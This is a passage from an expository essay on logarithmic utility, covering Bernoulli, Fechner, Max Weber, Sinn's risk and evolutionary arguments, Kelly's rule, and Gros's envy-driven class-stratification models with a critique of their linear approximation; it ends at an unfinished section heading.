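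The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a person with logarithmic utility would never risk everything, however large the prize. Bernoulli accepted this, and thought that anyone who risked everything was a simpleton. He defined wealth to include the ability to earn, which few gamblers can lose, so the case is rare. In *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2014) treat Bernoulli's function and the Weber–Fechner law as the same. They avoid the infinity by setting a floor at the smallest sum that still matters to the person.

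### How Fechner used Bernoulli

*Early Alternative Derivations of Fechner's Law* (Masin, Zudini and Antonelli, 2009) reports that Fechner quoted two passages from Bernoulli's paper in the first volume of the *Elements* and acknowledged that Bernoulli had based a logarithmic formula on them. Fechner considered his own derivation more general because it covered all sensations, whereas Bernoulli's covered only utility. Masin and colleagues object that he never gave a compelling reason why Bernoulli's premises should not extend to sensations. One of those premises, that a small gain in utility is proportional to the gain in wealth, is the same as Fechner's auxiliary principle.

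Masin and colleagues also derive Weber's law from Bernoulli's premises. Under logarithmic utility, raising wealth from x to x + Δx adds b · ln(1 + Δx/x) to utility, an amount that depends only on the relative increase. This establishes Weber's law for felt differences, but not yet for thresholds.

Thurstone derived the logarithm another way in 1931, by assuming that a person's desire for one more unit of a good is inversely proportional to the amount already owned. He thought it psychologically more plausible that the desire is inversely proportional to the satisfaction already obtained, but that assumption leads to a square-root curve much like Cramer's, and the logarithm fitted his data better.

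### Max Weber's objection

By the end of the nineteenth century, many economists explained the value of a good by its marginal utility, the usefulness of one more unit, which falls as a person acquires more of it. The economist Lujo Brentano (1908) argued in *Die Entwickelung der Wertlehre*, a lecture on the history of value theory, that the Weber–Fechner law was the foundation of this theory. The sociologist Max Weber (1908), who is not the Weber of Weber's law, disagreed. He argued in *Die Grenznutzlehre und das "psychophysische Grundgesetz"* ("Marginal utility theory and the 'fundamental law of psychophysics'") that economics needs no law of sensation.

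Max Weber conceded that Bernoulli had influenced Fechner, but pointed out that Malthus had influenced Darwin without either theory becoming a special case of the other. He also argued that psychophysics begins with an external stimulus and asks what sensation it causes, while economics begins with a need and asks what a person does about it. To show that needs do not follow a single curve, he asked readers to imagine the logarithmic curve for Tiffany vases, toilet paper and the services of a priest. Some needs stop abruptly once a person has had enough, and the need for alcohol can grow with drinking.

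In his view, marginal utility theory requires only three facts of everyday experience:

- People have needs that they can satisfy only with scarce goods or labour.
- As people consume more, most needs become less urgent, so that other needs take priority.
- People can plan, and can divide what they have among their needs according to the importance they attach to each.

The theory treats people as if they ran their lives like merchants keeping accounts. Max Weber observed that prices on the Berlin stock exchange came especially close to the theory's predictions. He attributed this to how unusually calculating people are there, not to any peculiarity in how traders sense a stimulus. Csontos (1998), in *Max Weber on the Methodological Foundations of Economic Theory*, reads Weber's essay as an attack on the broader doctrine that the social sciences must ultimately rest on laws of psychology.

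The argument succeeds against Brentano, since a theory of prices can work with any utility curve that flattens as consumption grows. But the three facts don't establish how quickly the curve flattens, and Bernoulli's questions can't be answered without knowing that. Cramer's square root is as consistent with everyday experience as the logarithm, yet it raises the highest price that a buyer with 100 ducats would pay for the 100-ducat ticket from 38.2 to 43.75 ducats. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn opens *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (Sinn, 1985) by complaining that economists can predict very little about behaviour under risk if they know only that utility rises with wealth, and perhaps that it rises ever more slowly. The Weber–Fechner law can then supply a hypothesis about the shape of the curve without serving as the foundation of economics. Max Weber's position allows this, because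 he accepted that findings from other sciences could matter in the empirical study of economic life.

### What Weber's law implies about risk

Sinn interprets Weber's law broadly, to mean that people perceive equal relative changes as equal, and assumes that this holds for wealth. Suppose a person with wealth a would pay at most p to insure against a random loss C. If their wealth and every possible loss were ten times larger, all the ratios would be the same. The problem should therefore look the same to them, and they should be willing to pay at most 10p.

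This condition rules out most utility functions. By a theorem of the mathematician János Aczél, the only increasing functions U(w) that satisfy it for every such problem are the logarithm and the powers of w, apart from changes of unit and starting point. Economists describe them by a single number ε, the degree of relative risk aversion:

U(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1 − ε) if ε ≠ 1, and U(w) = ln w if ε = 1.

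All of these functions have constant relative risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to gambling with a given share of wealth does not depend on how much wealth there is. But the number ε itself can take any value. For a buyer with 100 ducats, the highest acceptable price of the ticket that pays 100 or nothing varies widely:

| ε | Utility | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportional to wealth | 50.0 |
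| 0.5 | Proportional to the square root | 43.75 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 38.2 |
| 2 | −1/wealth | 29.3 |

If the buyer's wealth and the prize are both ten times as large, every price is also ten times as large. Weber's law is therefore compatible with all four rows, including the one with no risk aversion.

Getting the logarithm takes an extra step, which Sinn explains by splitting utility into two stages. The first turns wealth into felt satisfaction, u. If felt satisfaction follows Fechner's law, then u = ln w. The second stage, a function Ω, turns felt satisfaction into the utility that governs choices between gambles:

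U(w) = Ω(ln w).

Bernoulli's result requires Ω to be a straight line, so that a person averages felt satisfaction over the possible outcomes. If Ω(u) is −e^(−u) instead, U is −1/w and ε is 2. Two people can therefore get the same satisfaction as each other from any certain level of wealth and still disagree about a gamble, because one of them dislikes uncertainty in satisfaction itself. Sinn called ignoring this possibility Bernoulli's error.

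The assumption about wealth is also open to question. Sinn writes that it holds if people perceive wealth as they perceive, say, the length of a line, but gives no direct evidence that they do. The derivation shows what follows for risk if they do.

### Growth as a reason for the logarithm

Another argument for logarithmic utility does not rely on perception. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, Sinn (2003) asks which attitude to risk natural selection would favour. A population's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by each generation's growth factor, which is the number of surviving offspring per parent.

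Suppose that one population lives cautiously and has 1.05 surviving offspring per parent in every generation. Another lives riskily and has 1.8 in good generations and 0.5 in bad ones, which are equally likely. Both start with 1,000 members:

| | Cautious | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth factor | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Expected logarithm of the growth factor | +0.049 | −0.053 |
| Expected size after 100 generations | 131,501 | 1.17 billion |
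| Median size after 100 generations | 131,501 | 5 |

The risky population has the higher expected size only because of a small chance of enormous growth. A good generation followed by a bad one multiplies it by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so in the typical case of 50 good generations and 50 bad ones, it nearly dies out. It overtakes the cautious population only if at least 58 of the 100 generations are good, which has a probability of about 7%. Over 1,000 generations, its probability of overtaking is less than one in a million.

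Sinn's general proof takes logarithms, which turns the product of growth factors into a sum. If one population's growth factor has the higher expected logarithm, its expected lead, measured in logarithms, grows in proportion to the number of generations, T. The random variation in that lead grows only as the square root of T, so the probability that the other population keeps more than a vanishing share falls to zero as T increases. A population that maximises the expected logarithm of its growth factor therefore almost surely outgrows every population whose choices give a lower one.

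The proof requires that risks be independent across generations and that the variation in the logarithm of each generation's growth factor stay bounded. Sinn states the second condition for the growth factors themselves, not their logarithms. The proof also assumes that no population risks losing every member at once, because any population that keeps taking such a risk eventually dies out.

To get from offspring to wealth, Sinn also assumes that the number of surviving offspring is proportional to the parents' resources, as Malthus thought. Utility would still be logarithmic if the number were proportional to any fixed power of wealth, because ln(wᶜ) = c · ln w. But if more wealth does not allow very rich parents to have more children, utility must flatten faster than a logarithm at high levels of wealth, and Sinn expects that it does.

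Above all, every member of the population must share the same luck. In the example, a bad generation is bad for everyone, as in a drought. Suppose instead that each parent in the risky population has good or bad luck independently. In a large population, about half of the parents do well in every generation, so the population grows by a factor of close to 1.15 per generation and reaches about 1.17 billion after 100 generations, far larger than the cautious population. Selection then favours the higher expected value, and so near-indifference to risk. Sinn suggests that this may help explain why people sometimes risk their lives for their community and leave many personal risks uninsured.

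In his 2003 paper, Sinn partly withdraws the 1985 criticism and concedes that Bernoulli may have been right. He does not explain why selection and the Weber–Fechner law should both lead to the logarithm.

### Kelly's rule and individual preferences

Gamblers who reinvest their winnings face the same mathematics. In 1956 John L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, studied how much of one's money to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Suppose that a bet doubles the stake with probability q and otherwise loses it. A gambler who stakes a share f of the total each time has an expected log ratio per bet of

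q · ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 2q − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% each time. At 50% the rule is to stake nothing, in agreement with Bernoulli's advice against fair games. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of still having any money after ten bets is only 0.6%.

Kelly's gambler is in the same position as Sinn's population under shared risk, because a single fortune rises or falls as a whole and each result carries into the next round. Sinn cites Kelly, Henry Latané and Leo Breiman for showing the advantages of the logarithmic rule in such repeated gambles. Sinn also proves that the results of other rules shrink to nothing relative to those of the logarithmic rule.

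Neither result obliges an individual to want what the rule maximises. Consider three gamblers who will make 100 of the 60% bets and care only about their final wealth. All have constant relative risk aversion, but to different degrees:

| ε | Share staked on each bet | Median final wealth, as a multiple of the start | Expected final wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
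| 1 (Kelly's rule) | 20.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The first gambler knows that Kelly's rule would probably leave more money at the end, but values the small chance of a very large fortune enough to stake more. The third gives up some growth for protection against a bad run. Neither misjudges the probabilities, and neither would stake a different share if the series were longer. Almost surely ending up ahead is a reason to follow Kelly's rule only for someone who cares little about the size of the rare exceptions.

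Sinn's argument avoids this objection because it concerns which preferences survive, not which are reasonable. But it supports the logarithm only for the kinds of risk that a whole population shared. A coin toss between two players, as in Bernoulli's example, is a private risk, and for private risks the same argument implies that people would value a gamble at close to its expected value.

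## Envy measured against the average payoff: Gros's competing agents

In Bernoulli's theory, people judge an outcome against their own present wealth. Claudius Gros, a physicist at Goethe University Frankfurt, instead uses the average payoff in a society as the reference level. In *Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents*, Gros (2020) asked whether a society can split into classes when all its members start with the same opportunities. In his model it can, because each agent's reward includes an envy term that depends on the log ratio of its own result to the average. "Envy" here covers every comparison with the average, including the satisfaction of being ahead.

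### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

Gros introduces the model with friends who each buy a bottle for a wine tasting. Every cellar specialises in one quality of wine and stocks a single bottle of each vintage, so two friends who choose the same cellar cannot both get the best year. At the tasting they find out who made the better deal.

Each of M agents chooses among N options. An agent's strategy assigns a probability to each option. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one option, and a mixed strategy divides it among several. In Gros's terms, a payoff is what an agent gets from a particular option, and the agent's reward is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in its strategy.

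A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose there are only two friends and two cellars, one worth 1 and the other 0.8, and that sharing a cellar lowers each friend's reward by 0.3. If they go to different cellars, they are in equilibrium. The friend who gets 0.8 would like the other cellar to himself, but joining his friend there would leave him with only 0.7. The equilibrium is unequal, and nothing about the friends determines which one gets the better cellar.

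### The three terms of the payoff

In Gros's model, an agent that chooses option i receives

Eᵢ = v(qᵢ) − κ · nᵢ + ε · pᵢ · ln(R/R̄).

The basic utility v(qᵢ) is what an option is worth to an agent that has it alone. Each option has a quality q between 0 and 2, and v(q) = 1 − (1 − q)², so an option of quality 1 is worth 1 and options of quality 0 or 2 are worth nothing. In the wine story, the basic utility is the pleasure of the wine minus its price. Gros suggests that the pleasure grows as the logarithm of quality, much as in Bernoulli's theory, and approximates pleasure minus price by a parabola.

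The competition penalty is κ for each other agent that chooses the same option. Because strategies are probabilities, the model uses the expected number of such agents, nᵢ, which is the sum of the other agents' probabilities of choosing that option.

In the envy term, ε is the strength of envy, pᵢ is the agent's probability of choosing option i, R is the agent's reward, and R̄ is the average reward of all agents.

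Without envy, agents weigh only an option's quality against its crowding. For κ = 0.3 and 100 agents with 100 options, Gros found that pairs of agents took the best 35 options and single agents took another 30. Two agents on the top option get 0.70 each, less than the roughly 0.88 that an agent gets alone on an option just too poor to be worth sharing. The worst-off agents get about 0.58. Envy, once added, acts on this inequality. Gros calls the state without envy forced cooperation, since agents avoid each other only because crowding lowers their payoffs.

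### Why a logarithm, and why the factor p

Gros justifies the logarithm mainly by the Weber–Fechner law, which he takes to mean that the brain discounts sensory stimuli, numbers and time logarithmically. He also points out that the logarithm is positive for agents above the average and negative for agents below it. Close to the average, he adds, it reduces to the relative deviation, which economists already use in models of status seeking.

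The sign is a weak reason for choosing the logarithm, because any increasing function that equals zero at the average is also negative below it and positive above it. The appeal to the Weber–Fechner law is stronger, but Gros overstates the evidence in *Collective Strategy Condensation* (2021) when he calls logarithmic discounting well established. For numbers, he relies on Dehaene's 2003 article, which did not settle the question. The other works he cites for the logarithm concern vision, memory for time, music charts and the sizes of data files, and none of them measured how satisfied people are with a payoff.

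The logarithm determines how strongly an agent feels its position, and multiplying it by pᵢ makes the effect largest for the option the agent chooses most often. Suppose ε is 0.5 and an agent chooses one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If its reward is 20% above the average, the log ratio is 0.182, and the envy term adds 0.073 to the payoff of the favourite option but only 0.018 to the other. The favourite becomes more attractive, and the agent moves towards a pure strategy. If its reward is 20% below the average, the log ratio is −0.223. The favourite then loses 0.089 and the other option 0.022, so the agent spreads its choices more widely. Gros describes a "happy" agent as reinforcing its current strategy and an unhappy one as trying to change it.

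All of envy's influence on behaviour comes from this factor. Without it, the envy term would raise or lower the payoffs of all of an agent's options by the same amount, and the agent would choose as if there were no envy at all. The factor also allows an unhappy agent to dilute its envy. Averaged over a strategy, the term contributes

ε · ln(R/R̄) · Σp²,

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This sum is 1 for a pure strategy but only 0.1 for an agent that divides its choices evenly among ten options. The Weber–Fechner law gives no support to this part of the model, which is an assumption about how people react to dissatisfaction.

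The log ratio exists only for positive rewards, and Gros adds a rule that agents with negative rewards emigrate.

### How the agents adjust

The simulations start each agent with a random strategy and update all strategies by the replicator rule, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. Here it applies to the options within one agent's strategy:

new pᵢ = pᵢ · Eᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼEⱼ.

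The denominator is the agent's current average reward. Options with payoffs above this average gain probability, and those with payoffs below it lose probability. Gros adds a constant, usually 20, to every payoff in the rule to keep the numbers positive and the changes small. If two options are equally probable and have payoffs of 0.9 and 0.7, one update raises the probability of the better option from 50% to only 50.24%. If the payoffs stayed the same, that probability would be above 99% after 500 updates, and Gros ran 500,000.

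The agents never copy each other. Each can calculate its payoffs from only its own strategy, how crowded each option is and the average reward.

Gros uses the case of two agents to explain how envy produces mixed strategies. In the example of the two wine cellars, suppose first that the friends compare the basic utilities of 1 and 0.8, whose average is 0.9. The poorer friend's payoff is then

0.8 + ε · ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.8 − 0.118ε.

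Moving to the better cellar would give him 0.7, with no deduction for envy because he does not yet go there. The two payoffs are equal at ε = 0.85, and with stronger envy he sometimes visits the better cellar.

This calculation understates the effect. In the full model the agents compare rewards, and rewards already include envy. Being behind lowers the poorer friend's reward, which puts him further behind, while the richer friend's satisfaction raises the average. Once the rewards are consistent with each other, the switch happens at ε = 0.42, half the envy needed without this feedback. The friends' rewards at that point are 1.08 and 0.70.

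### The split into two classes

With 100 agents, 100 options and κ = 0.3, moderate envy changes little. At ε = 0.4, 90 agents still play pure strategies and the other 10 each play their own mixed strategy. The agents' rewards form a continuous spread, with no obvious divide between rich and poor.

At ε = 0.8, the same society has only two levels of reward. An upper class of 20 agents plays pure strategies, mostly on different options. The other 80 agents all play the same mixed strategy and receive the same reward. Every agent has the same payoff function, so only the random starting strategies determine each agent's class.

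Gros attributes the change to overcrowding among the mixed strategies. As envy grows, more of the agents with low rewards sample several options, and each looks for a different set. Eventually they run out of separate sets, their strategies overlap, and a single strategy covering most of the worthwhile options replaces them. Agents with high rewards have no reason to search, so their strategies stay distinct.

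The simulations ended in forced cooperation when ε was below 0.6 and in two classes when it was above about 0.75. Between these values either outcome could occur, and twenty runs at ε = 0.65 divided about evenly between them. The split into classes occurs at lower envy when competition is stiffer or there are more agents per option. Gros also obtained the split with 20 agents, and found only minor differences with 500 options.

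As envy rises further, the upper class shrinks, and above about ε = 2.2 usually only one member is left, which Gros calls monarchy. He also tested "communism", in which everyone plays the same mixed strategy. When he started from that state and added random disturbances of 1%, the society always split again. He repeated the test with ε up to 20, and the upper class always ended up with one or two agents.

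### What each class gets

To find the classes' rewards mathematically, Gros considers an option that the lower class uses and the upper class does not. Let R_L be the lower-class reward, M_L the number of lower-class agents and p the probability with which each of them chooses the option. In equilibrium, every option that a lower-class agent uses must have the same payoff, so

R_L = v − κ(M_L − 1)p + ε · p · ln(R_L/R̄).

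An upper-class agent that tried the option would face one more competitor, since a lower-class agent does not compete with itself. It would have no envy term there, because its own probability of choosing the option is zero. It would get

E_U = v − κM_L·p.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

R_L − E_U = p · [κ + ε · ln(R_L/R̄)].

If the two payoffs are equal, the bracket must be zero, and therefore

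R_L = R̄ · exp(−κ/ε).

At κ = 0.3 and ε = 0.8, the lower class gets 69% of the average reward.

The original paper justified the equality by the general principle that anyone playing against an evolutionarily stable strategy receives that strategy's own payoff. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every alternative does worse against it. Four months later, Gros conceded in *Correction to 'Self-induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents'* (2020) that this argument was not fully consistent. In the corrected version, stability means only that an intruder cannot do better than the lower class, so R_L − E_U cannot be negative. As envy grows, the logarithm lowers the bracket towards its minimum of zero. The transition occurs where the bracket reaches zero, which Gros calls the lock-in condition.

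The correction left the formulas and simulations unchanged, but it leaves a gap, because stability implies only that R_L is at least R̄ · exp(−κ/ε). The evidence that R_L stays exactly at this limit after the split comes mainly from the simulations, which agree with the formula.

The same algebra explains why all upper-class agents are equally well off even though their options differ in quality. Lower-class agents visit the better options more often, and the extra crowding cancels the advantage. An upper-class agent's money income, its reward without the envy term, is always R_L + κ.

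Gros also derived formulas for both rewards that depend only on κ, ε and the share of agents in the lower class. They still held when he replaced the parabolic utility function with a triangular one. With 80% of agents in the lower class, the formulas give a reward of 0.42 for the lower class and 1.37 for the upper class, although no option in the model has a basic utility above 1. The upper class's reward consists of 0.72 in income and 0.65 in satisfaction at being ahead. The lower class's income is about the same as its reward, because it spreads its choices over so many options that its envy nearly vanishes. About two-thirds of the gap in rewards is therefore psychological, and the gap in income is 0.30, which equals κ.

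Everyone has less money than in a society without envy:

| Money income (κ = 0.3, 100 agents, 100 options) | No envy | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Lowest | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Up to the transition, the average income hardly changes, because incomes fall at the top and bottom while those in between are reshuffled. Once the classes form, the average drops substantially as more agents move from the upper class to the lower. The total basic utility available stays the same throughout, and the losses arise because lower-class agents keep competing with each other and with the upper class.

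### Comparing incomes instead of rewards

One of the two referees who reviewed Gros's paper in 2020 encouraged him to look for payoff functions that were simpler and more realistic. Gros (2022), in *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies*, changed all three terms. The most important change is that agents now compare money incomes, so the envy term becomes

ε · pᵢ · ln(I/Ī),

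where I is the agent's income and Ī the average income. Comparing rewards had required agents to estimate how satisfied everyone else was, which Gros now considers less plausible. It had also made the definition circular, because an agent's reward depended on an envy term that depended on the reward.

Competition now reduces an agent's payoff by a share of the option's value instead of a fixed amount. Two agents who play the same option as a pure strategy each get half its value, and a third would get nothing, so no third agent joins them. The basic utilities run from 1 to 4, so values of ε cannot be compared with those in the earlier model.

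With 100 agents and 100 options, weak envy (ε = 1) again gives a continuous spread of incomes. At ε = 4 there are three classes instead of two. The slides of a talk by Gros, *Envy-induced collective strategy condensation*, give their sizes:

| Class | Agents | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 15 | Pure, each alone on an option except for visits from the lower class |
| Middle | 46 | Pure, in 23 pairs on the most valuable options |
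| Lower | 39 | One mixed strategy shared by all, covering 62 options |

The middle class appears because two agents who share one of the best options still each earn a reasonable income. If the option is worth 4, each gets 2, which is less than an agent could earn alone on an option worth 3. Middle-class incomes therefore lie on both sides of the average.

The classes differ clearly in income, but Gros found no gap between the rewards of the lower and middle classes. The factor p explains why. In a larger simulation, with 400 agents whose values of ε varied between 0 and 8, lower-class incomes were about 1.06 and the average was 1.525. If an agent with that lower-class income and an ε of 4 used only one option, envy would subtract 1.46 from its reward, more than its whole income. If the same agent spread its choices evenly over 60 options, it would lose only 0.02. A middle-class agent just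 below the average cannot reduce the effect of envy in this way, so it needs a clearly higher income to reach the same reward.

This is hard to accept as psychology. It implies that low-paid people can almost stop minding their pay by varying what they do, while people paid slightly below the average who stick to one occupation mind a great deal. It also affects the model's welfare results. As ε rises from 0 to 7, average income falls, but the average reward rises slightly, from 1.86 to 2.11, partly because envy hardly affects the poorest agents' rewards.

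The split persisted under several changes to the model. When agents differed in their strength of envy, the lower-class strategies were very similar rather than identical, and average income still fell as envy increased, from 1.85 at a mean ε of 1 to 1.58 at a mean ε of 4. A different rule for sharing crowded options changed the numerical results but not the split. Gros describes the equilibria as "local" because he checked that agents lose by making small changes to their strategies, but they might still gain from a large one.

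### How much depends on the logarithm

Gros varied the basic utility, the form of competition, the number of agents and the strength of envy, but he did not replace the logarithm with another function. Neither referee in 2020 asked about that choice. The simulations therefore show what follows from a logarithmic envy term and the other assumptions, but they are not evidence that people compare payoffs logarithmically.

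The algebra of the 2020 model gives some idea of what would change. Suppose that the envy term uses some other increasing function g(R/R̄) that is zero at the average. If two classes still form and lock in, the condition becomes

g(R_L/R̄) = −κ/ε.

The exponential in Gros's formula is the inverse of the logarithm, so another function would give a different lower-class reward relative to the average. The gap in money between the classes would still be κ, because the logarithm cancels out of that calculation. The choice of function matters more for the upper class's satisfaction and probably for the amount of envy at which the classes form. Gros expects any model with unequal options, competition and comparison between agents to behave in a qualitatively similar way, but presents this as a belief.

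Envy divides society in Gros's model, but it can equalise consumption in Friedman and Ostrov's *Conspicuous Consumption Dynamics* (2007). That paper distinguishes envy from pride and lets agents with identical preferences gradually adjust how much they consume. When envy is stronger, everyone ends up consuming the same amount, in what the paper calls a homogeneous "middle class". When pride is stronger, consumption is unequal, with a long tail of high spenders. Gros's envy term covers both feelings, and his agents compete for a limited set of options. So the conclusion that envy divides a society depends on how the modeller defines envy and what the agents can do about it.

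Gros has given different accounts of how the model relates to real societies. In his 2020 paper, he wrote that it was unclear whether the model describes human societies at all, and supposed that if it does, Western societies are still in the state of forced cooperation. In his 2022 paper, he tentatively placed them among the class-separated societies, based on a rough estimate of ε from bargaining experiments. He also noted there that real income distributions have no clear gaps between classes, although the model defines classes by such gaps.

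Gros was less cautious in a press release, Goethe University Frankfurt's *Physics* (2020), where he said that even an "ideal society" cannot remain stable in the long term, and that striving for a communist one therefore seems unrealistic. The simulations do not support such a broad claim, because "communism" in the model means only that all agents choose among the options with the same probabilities. Half a year later, Gros wrote that he used the word only as a label and did not mean to imply any political theory.

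## The linear approximation near the average and where it fails

When rewards are close to the average, the log ratio in Gros's envy term almost equals the relative deviation δ. Economists use the same approximation when they read a small change in a logarithm as a percentage change. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses it to interpret regressions that model the logarithm of an outcome. Under this approximation, a coefficient of 0.05 means that the outcome rises by 5%, which is close to the exact figure of 5.1%. A coefficient of 1 would mean a rise of 100%, but the exact figure is 172%.

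### The size of the error

Writing the logarithm as a power series shows what the approximation leaves out:

ln(1 + δ) = δ − δ²/2 + δ³/3 − δ⁴/4 + …

The linear approximation keeps δ and drops the rest. For small deviations nearly all of the error comes from the term δ²/2, so the approximation is off by about 5% when a payoff is 10% away from the reference level, and by about 10% when it is 20% away. Further out, the error grows quickly:

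| Payoff ÷ reference level | Linear value (δ) | Exact value, ln(1 + δ) | Linear value as a share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.303 | 39% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.693 | 72% |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.105 | 95% |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.095 | 105% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.405 | 123% |
| 2 | +1 | +0.693 | 144% |
| 10 | +9 | +2.303 | 391% |

The linear value is never below the exact logarithmic one, so it overstates gains and understates losses. A tenth of the average and ten times the average are equally far from the average on the log scale, but on the linear scale the tenfold payoff is ten times as far away as the smaller one. This is because an extra euro adds less to the logarithmic value the higher the payoff already is, whereas the linear approximation gives every euro the value it has at the average.

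Keeping more terms of the series helps only near the reference level. At δ = 0.5, the first two terms give 0.375, which is closer to the true value of 0.405 than the one-term estimate of 0.5. At δ = 9, they give −31.5, a loss, even though the payoff is ten times the reference level. The series converges to the logarithm only when δ is above −1 and no greater than 1, so payoffs of more than twice the reference level require the logarithm itself.

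At a payoff of zero, the linear form gives −1 and the logarithm is undefined. If satisfaction followed the linear form, a month at double the usual pay could make up for a month without pay, but under the logarithm no later month could. Researchers taking logarithms of data with zeros often add 1 to every number first, but the result then depends on the units. A rise from nothing to 100 euros counts as ln(101) = 4.62 in euros and as ln(10,001) = 9.21 in cents. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) recalculated effects published in the *American Economic Review* after multiplying the outcomes by 100, to see how much the choice of units had affected them.

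### The same step in the replicator equation

The same log ratio appears in evolutionary game theory. Suppose type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population and multiplies by a factor fᵢ in each generation, while the whole population multiplies by f̄. The type's new share is xᵢ · fᵢ/f̄, so the logarithm of its share changes by ln(fᵢ/f̄).

Now let a generation last a short time h, and write fᵢ = 1 + h·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the type's net number of offspring per head and unit of time. With ū for the population average, the linear approximation gives

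ln(fᵢ/f̄) = ln(1 + h·uᵢ) − ln(1 + h·ū) ≈ h · (uᵢ − ū).

Dividing by h and letting it shrink to zero produces the continuous replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (uᵢ − ū).

The approximation becomes exact as h goes to zero. Each step has an error of order h², and a fixed stretch of time contains 1/h steps, so the total error is of order h.

With steps of a realistic length, the dropped terms can change the outcome. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three step-by-step models that all lead to the replicator equation as the steps shrink. They applied each to a game in which players choose between two options, and each option gets worse as more players choose it. In the biological model, which uses the exact ratio fᵢ/f̄, the shares settled at the equilibrium for any step length. In the imitation model, people occasionally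 meet someone at random and may copy that person if the person is doing better. This gives xᵢ · [1 + h(uᵢ − ū)], which is the linear approximation of the exact ratio. With long steps, the shares never settled for some positions of the equilibrium, and for some they became chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. The third model is a learning rule that weights options by an exponential function of their payoffs. In that model, steps above a certain length led to chaos in almost every case.

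Gros's simulations use the exact ratio with very short steps. Adding 20 to every payoff in his update rule has the same effect as setting h to 1/20. For an option with a payoff of 0.9 when the agent's average is 0.8, the log ratio in one update is 0.0048, and the linear value agrees with it to three decimal places. A linear update rule would therefore make little difference, but the envy term involves much larger deviations.

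### What a linear envy term would do

In Gros's 2020 model with κ = 0.3, ε = 0.8 and 20 of the 100 agents in the upper class, neither class is close to the average:

| Class | Reward ÷ average reward | Log ratio | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2.25 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Lower | 0.69 | −0.375 | −0.31 |

At these rewards, the linear form would raise the upper class's satisfaction at being ahead from 0.65 to 1.00. But the rewards include envy, so they would change too. Gros mentions the linear form only as a limiting case and does not work out its consequences, so the calculation below adapts his derivation by replacing the logarithm with δ.

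The lock-in condition in Gros's correction becomes κ + ε·δ_L = 0, where δ_L is the lower class's relative deviation. Hence

R_L = R̄ · (1 − κ/ε).

For the upper class, Gros compares the payoffs that the two classes get from an option they share. The same comparison now gives

R_U − R_L = κ + ε·δ_U.

The left side is R̄ · (δ_U − δ_L), which equals R̄ · (δ_U + κ/ε) by the lock-in condition. The right side is ε · (δ_U + κ/ε). The two can be equal only if

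R̄ = ε and R_L = ε − κ.

At ε = 0.8, the average reward would have to be 0.8 and the lower-class reward 0.5, whatever the sizes of the classes.

The basic utilities of the options also determine the lower-class reward, because the probabilities in each agent's strategy must add up to 1. After lock-in, a lower-class agent visits an option of value v with probability (v − R_L)/(κM_L) if no upper-class agent uses it, and (v − κ − R_L)/(κM_L) if one does. Adding these up over all the options that the lower class uses gives

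Σ(v − R_L) = κM,

where M is the total number of agents. Neither ε nor the size of either class appears in this equation, and the form of the envy term does not matter either. Gros has a nearly identical formula, with M − 1 in place of M, for a society in which everyone plays the same strategy. For 100 agents, 100 options and κ = 0.3, it gives a reward of 0.417.

With the logarithm, the two requirements are compatible because the size of the upper class can adjust. The lower-class reward is 0.417 at ε = 0.8 with an upper class of 20%, and almost the same at ε = 2.2 with an upper class of a single agent. With the linear term, the lower-class reward is ε − κ, which does not depend on class sizes. It equals 0.417 only at ε ≈ 0.72, so Gros's class-separated state would exist at only one strength of envy.

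To see what might happen at other strengths, collect the two places where an agent's own probability p of choosing an option affects its payoff from that option. An agent does not compete with itself, and its envy is proportional to p. Together these contribute

p · (κ + ε·δ).

If the bracket is positive, an option becomes more attractive to an agent the more often the agent chooses it, and the agent drifts towards a pure strategy. If the bracket is negative, the agent spreads its choices across the options. In a large society with a linear envy term and ε below about 0.72, the bracket is positive for the lower class no matter how the agents divide into two classes, so the shared strategy would break up.

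Above 0.72 the bracket is negative and a lower class can last, but the upper class becomes unstable. An extra unit of reward adds ε/R̄ units of satisfaction, which count as reward in turn. In these states R̄ is smaller than ε, so each unit generates more than one further unit, and any small lead within the upper class grows. The lead stops growing only when one agent is far enough ahead to pull up the average. At ε = 0.8, a single leader among 100 agents would have a reward of about 39, although no option in the model is worth more than 1. With the logarithm, an extra unit of reward adds ε/R units of satisfaction, which is 0.59 for Gros's upper class and falls as an agent gets further ahead.

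Some kind of class separation might thus survive, but not an upper class of many equally happy agents. The calculation covers only large societies with two classes, and finding where the agents end up would take a simulation. It does show that the flattening of the logarithm is essential to Gros's 2020 result, so replacing the logarithm with a linear term would change that result.

The 2022 version is less sensitive, because agents compare money incomes and satisfaction cannot feed back into itself. In its simulation with 400 agents, a lower-class income of 1.06 against an average of 1.525 gives a log ratio of −0.364 and a relative deviation of −0.305, which is about 16% smaller in magnitude.

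### Comparing with everyone instead of the average

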